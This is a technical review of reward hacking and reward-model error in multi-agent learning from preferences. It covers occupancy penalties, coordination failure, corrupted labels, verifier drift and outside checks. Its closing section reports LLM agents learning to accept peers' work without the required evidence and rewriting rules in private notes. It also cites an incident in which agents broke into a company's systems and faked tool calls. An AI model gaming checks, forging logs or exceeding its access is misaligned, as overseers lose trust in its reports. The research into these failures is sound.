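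Laidlaw and colleagues, who proposed the reference-policy test for reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, suggest a different penalty for a single decision-maker, based on how far a policy's occupancy has moved from the reference policy's. Occupancy is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence, χ², the same quantity as D in conservative Q-learning but applied to occupancies instead of actions. It increases sharply when a policy makes a very rare combination more common. In the two heavy-tailed examples, χ² is about 100,000 and 10 billion, so the policy that goes further into the tail is penalized much more.

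This charge comes with a guarantee if the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an unrelated part with variance 1 − r², and no policy can raise the average of that part by more than √((1 − r²)χ²). Therefore

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1. With χ² = 16, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.5.

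For a team, this protection brings back the problem that Shao and colleagues found, because chi-squared divergence multiplies across independent agents. The counterfactual average avoids that growth but would give up some of the protection against reward-model errors. Suppose each of five independent agents always takes an action that it took half the time in the data. The resulting joint action was recorded once in 32 cases and now happens every time. If a reward model overrates that combination, the error occurs 32 times as often as before, but the counterfactual penalty is the same as for one agent. Shao and colleagues' guarantee covers sampling error in recorded rewards, not a reward model that consistently misjudges a combination.

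### Learning from partners who have changed

A team can also fail even when its reward function is perfect and its data cover every joint action. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) studied a common way of training several agents on a fixed dataset. Each agent improves its own action in response to its partners' recorded actions, even though the partners' policies have since changed.

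In their simplest example, two agents choose numbers x and y and share the reward x·y, which they know exactly. Suppose both currently choose 1, so the reward is 1, but each sees a recorded partner action of −1. Against a partner at −1, an agent does better by lowering its own number. If both lower their numbers by 0.1, each improves its response to the recorded action, but their shared reward falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

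In this case, the damage is temporary if the agents continue, because both choices eventually become negative and their product rises again. The damage is permanent when the recorded averages have opposite signs. Tilbury and colleagues drew a dataset uniformly from the whole square between −1 and 1, and by chance its averages were −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y. The x-agent therefore always moved up and the y-agent down, wherever they started. If their choices must stay between −1 and 1, they end at (1, −1), which gives the lowest possible reward.

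Greater variety in the data can make this worse. Another of the games has the reward

−(x² + y²) − 4x²y² + 5xy,

which is highest, at 0.56, when both agents choose 0.61 or both choose −0.61. If all the recorded actions are exactly 0.61, the agents learn the best policy. If the recordings still average 0.61 but have a standard deviation of 0.5, each agent settles at 0.44 and the reward is 0.43. If the recordings are centred on zero, both agents settle at zero, however large the dataset is. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, variety helped because the reward model had to learn from contrasts. Here the agents already know the reward, and variety only gives them more outdated partners to respond to.

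Lowering the estimates of uncertain rewards cannot fix this, because nothing about the reward is uncertain. Letting each agent respond to its partners' current policies would solve the problem in these small games. In larger tasks, however, the current joint action may be missing from the data, so its estimated value may be badly wrong. For this reason, CFCQL's version for continuous actions uses recorded partner actions, a choice that Shao and colleagues found critical to its performance. This keeps the value estimates close to the data, but the agents may miscoordinate.

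As a compromise, Tilbury and colleagues propose sampling recordings more often when their joint actions resemble those of the current policy. At (1, 1), the agents would then learn mostly from recordings in which both numbers were positive. This requires the dataset to contain enough such recordings.

*CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) generates the missing experience instead. It trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images, on recorded trajectories of the whole team. While the agents train, the model produces new trajectories, favouring those in which all agents act as they currently would, so the simulated partners change as the policies do. This method solved both of the games described above. Ordinary training failed on them even though the data covered all the possible actions, and so did adding synthetic data that did not follow the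 current policies.

In tests on simulated robots, with a different agent controlling each group of joints, CODA helped most when the recordings included some expert behaviour. On datasets of medium or poor quality, it did no better than synthetic data generated without using the current policies. Hedman and colleagues suggest that an improving team soon moves beyond the behaviour in such recordings, and the generator then has no reliable data to build on. CODA's generator also produces the reward for each simulated step. The original rewards are recorded, but the synthetic ones are learned estimates, and agents could presumably exploit errors in them.

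These failures occur in teams that learn from a fixed dataset. MAPoRL's agents hold new discussions throughout training, so they respond to their partners' current behaviour. Their reward model can still be out of date, because its training data come from earlier behaviour.

### Corrupted preferences

Coverage theorems normally assume uncorrupted labels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study the case where an attacker inspects the preference data and changes up to a fraction ε of it in any way. Their results are purely theoretical and cover a setting with several agents, each with its own preference labels and learned reward.

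Their method first fits each agent's reward with a procedure designed to limit the influence of corrupted comparisons. It then considers all reward functions that remain plausible and looks for a joint policy with a small Nash gap even under unfavourable ones. The guarantee depends on what the data covered before the attack:

| Coverage | Target | Part of the gap due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
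| Every direction in the feature space | Nash equilibrium | Roughly proportional to ε |
| An equilibrium and its one-agent deviations | Nash equilibrium | Proportional to √ε |
| An equilibrium and its one-agent deviations | Coarse correlated equilibrium | Proportional to √ε |

The square root makes a bound much weaker when corruption is rare. Reducing the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% cuts a bound proportional to ε by a factor of 100, but a bound proportional to √ε only by a factor of 10. Nika and colleagues note that single-agent methods have the same square-root dependence under weak coverage, and that nobody knows whether it can be improved. All three bounds also grow with the number of agents.

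Finding a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long even when the rewards are known. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal while the others follow it. Finding an approximate equilibrium of this kind takes quasi-polynomial time, slower than the usual standard for an efficient algorithm but far faster than trying every joint policy.

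The attacker in this theory can be any source of changed labels, including a bias that annotators share. If a shared preference for long answers changes 5% of the labels, the theory treats this as corruption with ε = 0.05. The guarantee therefore covers systematic mistakes that every member of an ensemble would learn and that averaging cannot remove. However, the method requires a known value of ε and assumes that rewards are linear in known features. The bound for full coverage also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. For ten steps, e^H is about 22,000, and an Overcooked episode has 400 steps.

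### Training without a separate reward model

If agents exploit errors in a reward model, one response is not to train one. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, learn the team's long-run values directly from preferences. The idea rests on a relationship between values and rewards. Let Q(s, a) be the long-run value of taking joint action a in state s, and V(s′) the value of the state that follows. The reward for the step must then be

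r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average of V(s′)),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With Q = 5, an average next value of 4 and γ = 0.9, the implied reward is 1.4. O-MAPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts Q until the formula predicts the preferences well.

The agents then imitate the recorded actions, weighting each one by e^((Q − V)/β), where β now sets how closely the policy stays to the data. With β = 1, an action worth one point more than the state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and an action worth two points less gets 0.14. This corresponds to maximising reward with a KL penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, so O-MAPL remains conservative without an explicit reward model.

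Bui and colleagues compared O-MAPL with a two-stage method that first fits a reward model and then trains the team on it. In the results below, the labels came from a rule that preferred trajectories from the better of two datasets. The figures are percentages of StarCraft II battles won, and "imitation" means copying the preferred trajectories.

| Battle | Imitation | Two-stage method | O-MAPL |
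|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 38.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Protoss, 20 against 20 | 39.8 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Terran, 20 against 20 | 13.1 | 8.8 | 23.0 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 23.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 24.8 |

O-MAPL led the two-stage method by 2 to 5 points with five agents and by 14 to 21 points with twenty. In the large battles, training on the learned reward was worse than simple imitation. Individual results have reported spreads of around 20 points, but the pattern is the same for all three kinds of army. The pattern was weaker when GPT-4o labelled the comparisons. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the reward model may not account for the whole gap.

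Reward errors can persist without a reward model, because the implied reward can be wrong for the same reasons as an explicit one. Single policies trained directly on preferences also overoptimise. O-MAPL's reliance on recorded actions should limit the damage, but it does not guarantee coordination. Bui and colleagues prove that the agents' separate policies together solve the team's imitation problem, provided that the team's policy must be a combination of independent ones. Suppose the data contain only two joint actions, (a1, b1) and (a2, b2), which are equally common and equally good. In the best independent imitation, each agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability, so the team produces a combination that is not in the data half the time.

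## Checks that come from outside the reward models

When a team of agents starts to produce joint actions that are not in the training data, an ensemble of reward models can't judge them reliably, because its scores never reveal an error that all its members share. Developers can get the missing information from fresh preference labels on the team's current behaviour, checks such as tests and formal proofs, or evidence that agents must produce to support their claims.

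### Labelling the team's current behaviour

A reward model is most accurate on behaviour that resembles its training data, and a team moves away from that behaviour faster than a single agent does. If each agent still acts as it did in the labelled data 90% of the time, and the agents change independently, all the agents in a team of eight will do so at once only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

MAGPIE fits a separate reward model for each agent and refits these models throughout training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* describes how the method keeps a store of the team's experience and takes from it the stretches that each agent's teacher compares, so the comparisons include recent behaviour. After each round of comparisons, MAGPIE updates the reward models and then recalculates the reward of everything in the store. Without this last step, called relabelling,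 the agents would keep learning from outdated scores. For example, a manoeuvre that an early reward model overrated by 3 points would keep its inflated reward until it dropped out of the store.

In a task where three agents spread out over landmarks, periodic labelling and relabelling were essential for successful learning. The experiment treated the two as one component, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

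MAGPIE's teachers were programs, so the labels took almost no time. At 300 comparisons per agent, a team of three agents would need 900 comparisons per round, which would take human teachers 15 hours at one minute each. Comparing the whole team's behaviour would need only a third as many labels, but the paper argues that such comparisons overload human judges. MAGPIE beat two methods that use whole-team labels, but the experimenters simulated overload by making the whole-team label random whenever the agents' individual preferences conflicted. This favours MAGPIE, since a person could often still tell which team did better.

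Fresh labels help only where the judge can recognise good work, which is hard when a team's transcript runs to thousands of steps. Agents can also exploit the judges. If people prefer polished discussions, each round of labelling teaches the reward models that preference again, and relabelling the stored experience applies it there too.

### Choosing what to label by disagreement

Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found no advantage in concentrating expensive labels on examples where the members of an ensemble disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that the ensemble's uncertainty in that study was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the similarity of members fine-tuned from one language model. Later results are mixed, and they too come from single policies or single reward models.

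The best recent evidence in favour comes from Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*. Their method draws 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for its favourite. If a share pⱼ of the models votes for response j, the disagreement is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

With five models, a unanimous vote gives a disagreement score of 0, and a 3–1–1 split gives 0.95. The method divides each batch of prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group. An outside judge labels pairs from the high-disagreement group, and the ensemble labels pairs from the other. The policy trains on both sets of labels, but the ensemble trains only on the outside judge's labels, because learning from its own would gradually corrupt it.

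For the same number of outside labels, policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters reached higher win rates with this method than with three competing methods. Some of this gain may come from the additional pairs that the ensemble itself labelled, rather than from a better choice of what to label. The outside judge was also a reward model, and it was used to measure the win rates, so the experiment could not reveal the judge's mistakes.

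Selecting prompts by disagreement would not catch a padded report that every reward model scores 8. The models would all vote for the report, so the prompt would go to the low-disagreement group and the ensemble would label the report as the better response. The method therefore directs outside labels away from the errors that the models share, where those labels are most needed.

Disagreement can also point to comparisons that people cannot settle. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used labels computed from known rewards. When the researchers switched to crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better by choosing its comparisons than by drawing them at random. They suspect that the labelers had different preferences. Singhal and colleagues try to avoid such cases by discarding close calls, pairs for which the reward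 models predict a preference between roughly 29% and 71%.

A comparison can reduce uncertainty and still be a poor training example. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested two established selection rules designed to find the best responses. These rules found good responses but often paired them with others that were almost as good, and the resulting datasets were worse than random ones. Rules designed to find pairs with a clear difference in quality worked better.

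In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected response pairs using the policy's own uncertainty and the gap in implied reward between the two responses, instead of ensemble disagreement. They found no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Their method was useful mainly for preventing collapse. In one set of runs with a small model, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points because some runs failed badly, while active selection left it unchanged. By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new uncertainty-based rule consistently improved on existing methods, with both real and synthetic preferences.

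Part of the labelling budget could reasonably go to work on which the reward models disagree, and the rest to a random sample of the team's current high-scoring work. If all the reward models overrate 2% of that high-scoring work, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one overrated case, though the judge would still have to notice it.

### Estimating shared error with two outside measures

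Outside information can also show how large the shared error is. Let R be the ensemble's mean score for an output, q its true quality and e = R − q the error. Nobody can observe q directly, but a developer may have two other measures of quality, q₁ = q + η₁ and q₂ = q + η₂, where η₁ and η₂ are their errors. Subtracting each measure from the ensemble's score gives

R − q₁ = e − η₁ and R − q₂ = e − η₂.

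If the three errors are uncorrelated, the covariance of these two differences is the variance of e. With only one outside measure, the developer would have to use the variance of e − η₁, which also includes that measure's noise.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* confirms this in a simulation with four reward models, where the true variance of e was 0.625. As the noise in the outside measures grew, the estimate from one measure rose from 0.62 to 1.63, while the estimate from two stayed at 0.62. Some of this variance comes from errors that the models do not share. For J reward models of equal accuracy, the shared part is

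variance of e − (average disagreement)/(J − 1),

where disagreement is again the variance of the scores, after removing any constant that a model adds to all of its own. In the simulation, the expected disagreement was 0.375, so the shared part was 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5.

The method depends on the outside measures making different mistakes from the ensemble and from each other. If two outside judges also give the padded report an 8, both differences are zero and the method detects no error. Choosing judges from different model families does not guarantee independence. In the paper, the rankings of two such reward models had a correlation of 0.42 on school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. The negative correlation means that at least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on those requests.

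This estimate is the basis of the paper's certificate, the limit on a search's loss of quality that was valid but uninformative with 80 pairs of answers because of its large safety margin. For each of m problems, the developer draws two answers and works out how much R − q₁ and R − q₂ change from one answer to the other. Multiplying the two changes, halving the product and averaging over the problems gives an estimate v̂ of the error variance. With a chance of at most δ of being wrong, the true variance is no larger than

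v̂ + C₁C₂ · √(log(1/δ) / (2m)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the largest changes possible. The paper used m = 80, C₁ = C₂ = 2 and δ = 0.025, so the second term was 0.61. The typical v̂ was only 0.017. The safety margin was thus about 36 times as large as the quantity it was protecting. The margin shrinks with the square root of m, so reducing it 36-fold takes about 1,300 times as many pairs, which explains the estimate of 100,000.

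Checking the 200,000 answers in those pairs is easy if a program can do it, but a person who needed five minutes per answer would take almost 17,000 hours. The certificate also applies only to answers drawn from the same distribution as the checked ones, so it would stop applying as training changed the team. If training used the outside measures as rewards, the agents could learn to exploit errors in those measures too.

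The test did not cover the hardest part of the problem, which arises when exact answers are unavailable. One of its two measures was an exact comparison with the known answer, which has no error, so that measure alone is enough to calculate the variance. Developers need a second measure only when they have no exact answers, and it is then much harder to show that the two measures are independent.

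### Tests, proofs and verifiers that drift

Where exact checks exist, developers can put them in the reward or use them as a gate, so that a learned score for clarity counts only if the program passes its tests. Running tests usually takes little compute, although writing good ones can be laborious. Agents may exploit a faulty test and copy the trick from each other. Getting an incorrect proof past a proof checker is much harder, but the checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what the user meant. An agent asked to prove something about all whole numbers could state and prove it only for even numbers and still pass. Many of the tasks for which developers want a reward model, such as judging whether a summary is clear, have no exact check.

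A language model can serve as the verifier for those tasks, but one from the policy's own model family may drift with the policy during training and stop being an outside check. Suppose 60% of a team's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 62% of all answers, and 87% of those are correct. If it later accepts 95% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, it accepts 93% of all answers, but only 61% of those are correct, barely above the 60% without a verifier.

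The tests for drift that Zhang found run the verifier on benchmarks for critics, but a fixed benchmark may miss new mistakes that the team makes as it changes. A developer could instead test the verifier on a sample of the team's latest answers, if someone can establish which ones are correct.

One way to keep a verifier independent is to train it on something other than a language model's opinion. CriticLean, which Zhang describes as one of few such methods, trains a critic by reinforcement learning on results from Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies mathematical statements and proofs. This gives the critic outside correction, but only on material that can be expressed in Lean. On anything else, the critic is still a learned model that agents could exploit. Some newer methods do the opposite. CoMAS, for instance, builds its rewards from the agents' own discussions, which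 avoids the cost of outside labels but loses the information they would provide.

### Approving work unseen

Agents can also check each other's work, but they may learn to approve it without looking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens with two copies of one language model, using a ten-round game that Xinrui Shi and colleagues designed. In each round, each agent solves its own task, exchanges short messages with the other, and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of that work. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so the rules require them to reject everything.

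The game's written reward favors accepting work that an agent has not checked. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the actual quality of the work. If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it unseen earns 10(1 − p), so accepting scores higher whenever p is above one half. The agents' work was correct 87% of the time, so accepting would average 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. A reward model that learned to predict whether verdicts are right would create the same incentive.

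The agents learned this during the game, without any change to their weights. After each round, they found out whether their verdicts had been right and wrote a private note for later rounds. An agent that obeyed the rules was usually told that it had been wrong to reject, and many agents then wrote notes that relaxed the rules. Neither agent accepted without the log in the first round, but over all ten rounds, both did so 65% of the time.

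Punishing agents for accepting bad work seems an obvious solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1 point, with an additional penalty λ for accepting wrong work. The average rewards for a verdict without evidence are then

- accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting earns more reward as long as λ is below (4p − 2)/(1 − p). This threshold is about 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99, so the penalty has to grow as the agents improve. A penalty of 12 would stop working once accuracy passed 87.5%.

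Luo and colleagues instead base the training reward on whether the evidence arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 point for every value of p. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting unseen work, so agents have a reason to send and request logs. A program cuts the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as received if at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages.

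The training method, a form of GRPO, also gives each type of output its own reward. A message earns the average of both agents' verdict rewards, and a private note earns the reward for the agent's next verdict. Work on an agent's own task earns 1 point if the answer is correct and loses 1 point if it is not. Leaving out this task reward lowered task success from 86.7% to 80.8% in a comparison after four rounds of updates.

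Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 192 six-round games, then tested it in full ten-round games on ten new series of tasks. The agents still received the game's misleading feedback. The figures are percentages. The first two rows cover games in which the log was too long to send, and the third also includes games in which the agents could send it.

| | Before training | After training |
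|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |

In the study that introduced the game, ten models that had not trained for it accepted each other's unseen work in 14% to 85% of rounds on the same tasks. The improvement held with reworded rules and different message lengths. When a trained agent played with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so its behaviour did not depend on having a trained partner. Trained agents still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rules after being told they were wrong, but such a note led to an unsupported acceptance in the next round only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

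These results show that the agents learned to wait for the log, but not that they learned to read it carefully. Once a log arrives, an agent that accepts the work without reading the log earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 points on average, and careful reading can add at most 0.26. In games where the agents could send the log, the published percentages imply that trained agents accepted wrong work in about 15 of 28 cases, compared with 18 of 26 before training. That difference is too small to show that they became better reviewers.

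When the log cannot be sent, following the rule means rejecting all work, including the 87% that is correct. That may be worthwhile if one bad piece of work could do serious harm, but not if the team can easily fix mistakes later. Teams would also need enough room to send the evidence and enough time to read it. Training needs tasks with known answers, because the reward for a verdict with evidence depends on whether the work was correct.

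Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents and one type of rule. They expect the approach to work for similar rules, such as approving code only after its tests have passed, but not for rules that require judging whether the evidence is good enough. A program can confirm that the reviewer received a set of sources, but not that a summary represents them fairly.

Agents could also forge the evidence. Luo and colleagues point to a July 2026 incident in which agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Investigators found that the agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. Signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit, would make such forgery harder. The reviewer would then know the log was genuine, but would still have to find any mistakes in it.
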